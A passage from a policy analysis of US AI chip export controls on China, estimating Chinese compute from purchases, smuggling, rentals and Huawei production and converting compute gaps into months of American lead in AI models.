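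A colleague working separately also estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, in ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis of the same title. He calculated that China's AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of the country's chips are in use at any moment. He considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

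The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since put the total at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report from October 2026. The estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because of real growth and partly because the methods differ.

China's official figure for its AI compute at the end of September 2026 is 2,592 exaflops, according to a report from a Chinese industry conference, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, and half as many if they count 8-bit ones. Both are below the 3.6 million or so left in China after subtracting rented chips from the Institute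 for Progress total.

### Legal purchases

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of the estimate because they appear in sellers' accounts. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had legally bought about 2 million foreign AI chips by April 2026. Three-quarters were H20s, but these supplied only about half of the chips' combined computing power.

Legal supply has since shifted towards weaker products. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. They have also ordered more than 6 million of a newer compliant card, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The compliant cards they have been buying mostly suit simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model answers.

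### Diverted chips

The most careful estimate of smuggling comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) averages two methods and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were diverted to China. The first started from cases alleged in indictments and press reports, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Alleged cases involving Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI discounted allegations that may be false, then scaled up for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

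The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI's central guess was 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The known cases imply eight times as much total smuggling if the share is 10 percent as they do if it is 80 percent.

A newer and much higher estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that the restricted Nvidia hardware in China draws more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all of them are B200s. That would be about 3.75 million H100-equivalents, or most of what the Institute for Progress estimates China has from every source. The conversion assumes that the chips alone draw all the power. It seems more likely that SemiAnalysis also counted the rest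 of the servers and their cooling, in which case the number of chips would be lower.

### Rented chips

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is roughly what remains after subtracting American laboratories' rentals, so it shows what is possible more than what is likely. The lower bound is probably closer to the truth because it matches reported deals.

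Rented chips matter more to frontier training than to Chinese compute overall, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that they supply a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third equals the compute of about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies can't buy Blackwell chips legally, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them.

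Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration should make monitoring easier for BIS, but the rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS interprets its exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company whose core business is recommending short videos, and which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

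Chinese firms may also look for chips inside the United States. BIS has few means of stopping them because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

### Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips during the year, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are on average nearly seven times as fast, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made the more generous assumption that Huawei would produce 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found the computing power of Huawei's chips falling from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

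The optimistic case for China rests on its capacity to make processors. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, but it is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. Epoch AI finds that memory is what limits Huawei for now. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, half will use a slower type, and the rest need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory controls of December 2024 may therefore be holding back Chinese production more than the better-known limits on processors.

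### Why counting chips misleads

Older comparisons also look different in terms of compute rather than chip counts. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total consisted of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, 790,000 A800s and H800s, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, China's chips are equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100s, depending on the mix of models.

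CSIS also appears to have projected too many chips of each kind. ChinaTalk later counted about 1.5 million H20s, fewer than 240,000 A800s and H800s, and 1.25 million of Huawei's main AI chips. But CSIS also left out smuggled and rented chips, which were too hard to count or beyond the scope of its paper. Its total could be about right only if these errors cancel out.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they count peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its fast memory may make it better than an H100 at running a finished model for users. The unit probably overstates the usable power of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of their theoretical speed unused. It may also overstate the usable power of smuggled chips, because Nvidia won't repair clusters built from them.

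### The Rhodium Group scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected the compute gap to 2030 under two American policies. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented chips.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027, then falls to 5x by 2030 if China struggles to expand its chip production and to 3x if it succeeds.

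In the strict scenario, the government enforces the rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap widens from 6x to 12x in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17x if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5x if production grows fast.

The ratios are easier to compare as Chinese compute in 2030 relative to the American installed base:

| US policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
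|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 20 percent (5x) | 33 percent (3x) |
| Strict | 6 percent (17x) | 20 percent (5x) |

Strict enforcement lowers China's share by about 14 percentage points in either column, and slow Chinese production lowers it by about the same amount in either row. American policy and Chinese production therefore matter about equally in these projections for 2030. The drop from 17x to 5x is much larger than the drop from 5x to 3x, even though China's share changes by about the same amount, because a ratio changes quickly when the smaller number is close to zero. The percentages are approximate because they come from Rhodium's rounded ratios and assume that the American total is the same in both scenarios.

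American policy matters more in 2027, because Chinese factories can't expand much in a year, while BIS can cut off rentals within months. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to rentals and another fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If both disappeared, a gap of 6x would widen to 10x or 11x, close to Rhodium's figure. But enforcement can't remove smuggled chips already running in China, so some of the increase would have to come from American companies adding new chips faster than Chinese companies do.

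The Institute for Progress puts the current gap at about 16x, well above Rhodium's starting point, but its figure compares compute used for training. Because the two figures measure different things, tracking the gap over time requires using the same one throughout.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between its two scenarios, because of worries about Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House. It also argues that under either policy, the US government would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals. The government can't get much from Beijing in return for licensed access while Chinese companies can get the same chips without a licence.

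### What BIS can check after a sale

The case of the company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

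BIS had been slow to act. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. On 23 November 2026, after leaks about a relationship between Jensen Huang and a Megaspeed executive, the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the list, though this can't recover the chips already missing.

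BIS has the legal power to inspect export documents and visit data centres. Its records show what exporters have shipped, but usually not what a data centre holds today. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does with the chips only if they know that the reseller plans to divert them. Inspections can also fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels.

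Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out ten checks that could be in place within about a year. They fall into three groups:

- Location checks establish whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, video inspections as moderately effective, and paper records as weak. They also give a high rating to asking customers at random to send a chip back at short notice. A cheaper check, which they rate just as highly, measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.
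- User checks establish who is really buying or renting. Exporters would search company records for hidden owners, and independent auditors would confirm that they had done so. Both checks get a medium rating.
- Use checks compare what a customer says it will do with the chips with its known line of business, which is a weak test, or audit how much compute a cloud company supplies to each customer, which is a better one.

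Location checks can expose diverted chips but not rentals, because a rented chip in Johor is where its owner said it would be. Addressing rentals requires checks on who uses the chips and for what, and Avellar and Grunewald rate none of these checks as highly effective. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had begun tracking its chips' location, and this tracking should therefore reduce smuggling more than renting.

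Funding is another limit. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald consider too little to close the agency's resource gap. They propose leaving much of the checking to exporters and accredited auditors. Exporters have an interest in not finding problems with their own customers, so the auditors' independence would be important.

### What China would have bought without the controls

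The compute gap alone doesn't show what the controls achieved, because American companies spend far more than Chinese ones and would be ahead anyway. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. If both groups could buy the same chips at the same prices and spent the same share of their budgets on them, the Americans would add about 7.5 times as much compute.

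The Institute for Progress estimated that the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 would be between 21x and 49x if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. Comparing this with the spending ratio suggests that watertight controls would deny China between two-thirds and 85 percent of the new compute its companies could otherwise have afforded. The comparison is crude because investment budgets also cover buildings and power. The actual controls deny China less because its companies still get some of this compute through smuggling and rentals.

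Chinese budgets might also have been larger without the controls, since companies don't budget for chips they can't get. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's problem was the chip bans, never money. Chip prices in China support his claim. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which puts Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 at well over 5 million and supply at no more than 3.5 million. But Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that both limited capital and export controls hold back Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. The controls therefore probably deny more compute to ByteDance or Alibaba than to a small laboratory that could not have paid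 for a large cluster anyway.

Without the controls, electricity would not have limited China's computing power much. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead of the United States and its allies on energy and well behind on chips. Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but it has only about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

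The world supply of chips would have been a tighter limit on what China could buy. American companies can't get enough AI chips either, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. Without controls, many of the chips sold to China would have come out of American orders, so the controls probably give American companies more computing power as well as leaving China with less.

Beijing has also restricted imports of the H20 and, later, the H200. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, some Chinese commentators favoured buying the H200 because they thought their companies had enough ideas and engineers but too little compute. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong provide about an eighth as much compute as the Institute for Progress estimates China has.

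Washington approved the sale of the chips in that eighth, so the American controls did not directly deny them to China. But Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely until October 2022, and Beijing started turning chips away only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. If that experience partly explains the refusal, the controls are indirectly responsible for some of the idle chips in Hong Kong.

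## How large a lead in AI the controls buy

A compute gap helps the United States only if American models end up better than Chinese ones. Compute improves models in three ways, and a shortage of chips holds a developer back in all three.

The most familiar use of compute is training. A model trained with more compute on more text predicts text better, and the improvement follows a smooth curve called a scaling law, which developers use to forecast a model's quality before they pay to train it. Developers also need compute to test new training methods, usually on many small models first. Most ideas fail, so a laboratory with more chips finds more of the ones that work. Finally, answering users takes compute, and users bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Someone who stole a finished model would still need a great many chips to deploy it widely.

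Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, concludes that better algorithms are a product of compute and can't replace it. This conclusion holds for discovering algorithms, but a rival can sometimes copy one with much less compute than it took to discover.

### Turning a compute gap into months

Researchers combine hardware and algorithms in one measure, effective compute, which is the amount of arithmetic multiplied by the efficiency of the method. A method that needs half the arithmetic for the same result doubles effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast efficiency improves, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year. If the arithmetic in the largest training runs also grows about 3.2-fold a year, their effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

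Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and a rival always has 1/*R* as much. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when its own growth has made up for the gap, so that *gᵗ* = *R*. Taking logarithms gives:

*lead in years = ln R / ln g*

Rhodium Group's scenarios for the rest of the decade include gaps of 5x, 12x and 17x.

| Compute gap (*R*) | Lead at tenfold yearly growth | Lead at 3.2-fold yearly growth |
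|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.7 years (8 months) | 1.4 years (17 months) |
| 12x | 1.1 years (13 months) | 2.2 years (26 months) |
| 17x | 1.2 years (15 months) | 2.5 years (30 months) |

The US lead in time grows much more slowly than the gap in compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, each halving of China's compute adds 3.6 months to the lead, however much compute China starts with.

The table gives the whole lead, much of which would exist without any controls. The largest American cloud companies planned to invest about 7.5 times as much as their Chinese counterparts in 2026. If that had produced a compute gap of 7.5x, the formula would give a lead of about 10 months. The Institute for Progress put the gap in newly made compute at between 21x and 49x if no chips reached China, which gives 16 to 20 months. Controls that let no chips through would therefore have added roughly 5 to 10 months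 to the lead.

The difference in lead between Rhodium's two policies is smaller than that. By 2030, the lead is about six months longer under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and less than three months longer if it grows fast.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best documented measurement of the American lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best public American models. CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations to estimate how hard each question is and how able each AI model is, based on the pattern of right and wrong answers. The American model with similar ability was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

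DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5, the leading American model, scored 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers may train on public questions, sometimes unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

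Most other measurements give somewhat shorter lags. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that open models have been four months behind closed ones, on average, since January 2026. Because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, this suggests a smaller national gap in 2026 than CAISI found. In cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

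The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index after its release in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the frontier at cyber tasks. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth on the index, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. An average over a year or two is therefore more informative than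 any one ranking.

Some widely quoted figures can't be converted into months. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. When both models answer most of the questions correctly, their scores are likely to be close. Harder questions might show a much larger gap, as PortBench did between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

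All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies also have stronger models that they keep to themselves or share narrowly. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The American lead might be longer if such models were counted, but outsiders don't know what models Chinese laboratories are holding back.

Most of the evidence puts the public lead at four to eight months. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI risk, gives a lead of six and a half months and a compute gap of about 16x. At tenfold annual growth, the formula converts a 16x gap into a lead of 14 months, more than twice the measured one. A lead of six and a half months corresponds to a gap of 3.5x, so Chinese developers are doing about as well as the formula would predict if they had four or five times as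 much compute as they do.

### Why the lead is shorter than the formula gives

Part of the discrepancy may come from using national totals, which Harithas doubted were the right thing to count. The lead at the frontier depends on the gap between the best-equipped laboratory on each side. If the leading American laboratory has 20 percent of American compute and one Chinese laboratory gets 60 percent of China's, a national gap of 12x shrinks to 4x between the two laboratories, and the lead at tenfold growth falls from 13 months to seven. These shares are only illustrative, but they show how Beijing could shorten the lead by several months by concentrating the chips China already has in one laboratory.

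There is little sign that Beijing has concentrated Chinese companies' chips in this way. Mint reports that China has more than 1,100 language models and that competition has caused a price war. The chips would be hard to combine into one training run because they belong to rival companies, are in several countries and differ in design, and many are already being used to serve users. China could concentrate its chips in an emergency, but this probably doesn't explain the present gap.

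A follower also needs less compute for experiments. The leader uses compute on every idea that fails, while a rival that reads about the successful one in a published paper can put more of its compute into the final training run. The formula already assumes that both sides use equally good algorithms. Published methods make that assumption more realistic, and the compute saved on experiments shortens the lead further.

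Distillation lets a follower copy results as well as methods. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

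Distillation can keep a developer close behind the leader, but it can hardly put it in front, because somebody else has to build the stronger model first. It also requires a capable model to start with and enough chips to train it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would mostly slow the updates between major releases, while limits on rented compute would hit the large training runs behind the flagship models. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Better evidence may come soon, because American companies have been improving their defences. If the lag widens before the new limits on rentals can affect training, distillation had probably done a lot to keep it small.

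The 16x figure could also be too high, since estimates of smuggled and rented chips are so uncertain. Part of the discrepancy would then disappear without any of these explanations.

### DeepSeek and the dispute over efficiency

DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, made the argument about whether ingenuity can replace chips famous. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, a month later. R1 rivalled the best American models, and the public learned that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on training while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, which 80,000 Hours calls the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history.

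DeepSeek's technical report on V3 reaches the $5.6 million figure by pricing the final training run's 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The figure is a fair price for that run, but it leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to become able to train the model.

The engineering was still impressive. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few at a time. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) are active for any one word. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than longer ones, and wrote its own communication software to make up for the H800's slow links.

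According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3 took about a sixth as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2025 version of V3 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-4 had scored 126 two years before. Matching GPT-4 after two years with a sixth of the compute would mean that efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year. V3 scored higher than GPT-4, so the true rate was higher, perhaps close to the usual estimates of three- to fourfold. On this evidence, DeepSeek kept up with the trend in efficiency but did not break from it, which is still a considerable achievement for a small company.

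Other entries in the same data support the case of the sceptics of compute. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, took roughly a hundred times as much compute as V3 and scored 139, only two points more. A company can evidently waste a large advantage in chips, and the formula predicts poorly for any single pair of models.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had made the controls more important. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of his company's leading models, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He added that developers tend to spend what they save through efficiency on training a better model. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, which China could not get if the controls held.

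Critics drew the opposite lesson, that clever software defeats limits on hardware. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had made this case in *Whack-a-Chip*, two months before R1 appeared. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and had trained on H20s, which were legal to buy. In Tencent's published training code, they found techniques for getting more out of weak chips, such as using a mixture of experts, using 16-bit numbers and splitting the model across the memory of many chips. As such methods improve, chips below a fixed threshold can train better models. The government can then keep lowering the threshold, with Nvidia designing a new chip each time, or give up on thresholds. Gupta and colleagues preferred that the government identify harmful uses of AI and train test models on weak chips to see what China could achieve.

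They were right that a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. A chip that could not have trained a frontier model in 2022 may well be able to train a model of the same quality in 2026. But most of the techniques they list came from American companies and universities, and anyone can use them. When a method doubles what every chip can do, it doubles the output of American chips too, so *R* stays the same. The United States therefore keeps its lead, even though it loses the ability to keep China below a fixed level of capability.

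Their example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than with the closed models at the frontier. They also described the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic speed is about 15 percent of the H100's. The correct figure makes Tencent's engineering look better, but it also means Tencent needed many more chips for the same work.

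Chinese companies' behaviour since 2024 counts against the strong form of the argument. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia and that DeepSeek used banned chips for its latest model. Companies would have little reason to do this if their software could make up for weak hardware. But Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3 percent figure, thinks Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to the available hardware could weaken the effect of the restrictions.

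### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has long said that his company's main problem is chips, not money, and others in China agree. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Such statements deserve some caution, because a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model, and complaints from Chinese customers help those in Washington who want to sell to them. But the statements are consistent with how the companies spend their money.

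More specific evidence appeared once the rule on rented chips took effect in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release came as close to the frontier as before, a one-year gap would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, adding three months to the company's average lag. The lag would grow by more if the releases also became weaker.

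Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A source told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation were partly to blame for the delay and that the new limits on compute could push the release into 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model instead, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the compute shortage will have set Z.ai back less than the delay suggests.

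The effect will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. The national lead depends on whichever Chinese company is least affected, so a rule that severely hampers Moonshot could leave the lead almost unchanged if DeepSeek is unaffected.

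### Faster progress makes the lead shorter and more valuable

The formula divides by *g*, so the same compute gap gives a shorter lead when progress speeds up. Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

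Suppose a Chinese model's loss is 0.05 higher than the best American model's. That gap equals a lag of 27 months at the old pace of progress, but less than four months at the new pace. But six months at the new pace lowers the loss by 0.078, almost as much as the drop from GPT-3.5 (0.99) to GPT-4 (0.91). A six-month lead in 2026 may therefore mean a greater difference in ability than a two-year lead did in 2024.

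A factor of seven is probably too high for the industry as a whole, though, so not every lead in the table should be divided by it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The sudden fall in loss may be OpenAI catching up on delayed work, in which case progress elsewhere need not have accelerated as much. Loss also leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Chan thinks distillation helps most at that later stage. Progress still seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of this in three of four measures of capability by April, and traced it to reasoning models.

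### The target of 12 to 24 months

Few people have said how large the lead should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI reports asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. One exception is Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026, which argues that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in the chip controls and curb distillation, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

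At first sight, the formula supports this. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That gap gives a lead of 12 or 13 months at tenfold yearly growth and 25 months at 3.2-fold growth, which almost exactly matches Anthropic's range.

The measurements are less encouraging. The compute gap may already be larger than 11x, if the estimate of 16x is right, yet the public lead is four to eight months. If Chinese developers keep making up for a 4.6x disadvantage in compute, as the measured lag of six and a half months implies, a 12-month lead would require a gap of about 46x. That is near the top of what the Institute for Progress expected from controls that let no chips through. Even very strict chip controls would therefore barely reach the lower end of the target unless distillation and the other ways of catching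 up were also curbed.

With such success, a 12-month lead looks attainable, because the largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months. A 24-month lead has no such precedent, and if compute grows tenfold a year, it would require a 100-fold compute gap even if nothing leaked.

The upper end also fits badly with the rest of Anthropic's paper, which expects a "great acceleration" in AI. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, a gap of 11x would give a lead of only six months. Anthropic argues, however, that an advantage in compute compounds, because the side with more chips finds better algorithms and has better models to help with the research. If China couldn't copy those gains, *R* would grow every year instead of staying fixed, and the formula would underestimate the lead.

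## How long the lead lasts

Controls that lengthen the American lead now could shorten it later. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips buys Huawei's instead, and Huawei can spend the money on making better ones. Nvidia and its suppliers also lose sales that would have helped pay for their research. If both effects are strong, China will eventually have more and better chips than it would have had without the controls.

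### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with some corporate funding, believes this is already happening. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) writes that five years ago Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology and wrote their software for Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei has since expanded its research and production while shielded from competitors. Castro thinks Chinese firms had little choice, because nobody can build a billion-dollar business on a supplier that the next rule might cut off.

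Charles Wessner of CSIS, in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they can't secure lasting American leadership. In March, he and two colleagues had argued that allied controls were strengthening China's push to make its own chips.

China's drive to make its own chips is much older than the controls. The Chinese government issued a national policy for the chip industry in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A roadmap published the next year set the goal of largely replacing imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out. Both sides of the debate over whether the controls spurred this drive can cite the state's chip funds, which Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls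 failed?* puts at $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. The first fund came four years before the United States began the present series of controls by restricting chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE, and the largest came two years after the October 2022 rule.

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from a 2007 BIS rule restricting goods that China's military could use. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then removed 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods on the final list with firms that had imported only the goods BIS removed. In the first group, the value of controlled imports from the United States fell by almost 90 percent of its earlier average. These firms' research spending rose by 49 percent relative to the second group, and their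 patent applications by 41 percent. Among Chinese companies that already supplied such goods, patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled.

A patent is far from a working substitute, and AI chips are harder to replace than most goods because they depend on suppliers in several countries. But Liu and colleagues found the increase in innovation mainly among firms that the state did not own, which helps to settle the argument between Castro and his critics. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency since 2014, but private companies kept buying American chips because they were the best available. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to want self-sufficiency too. They probably didn't create Beijing's policy, but they made it more likely to work.

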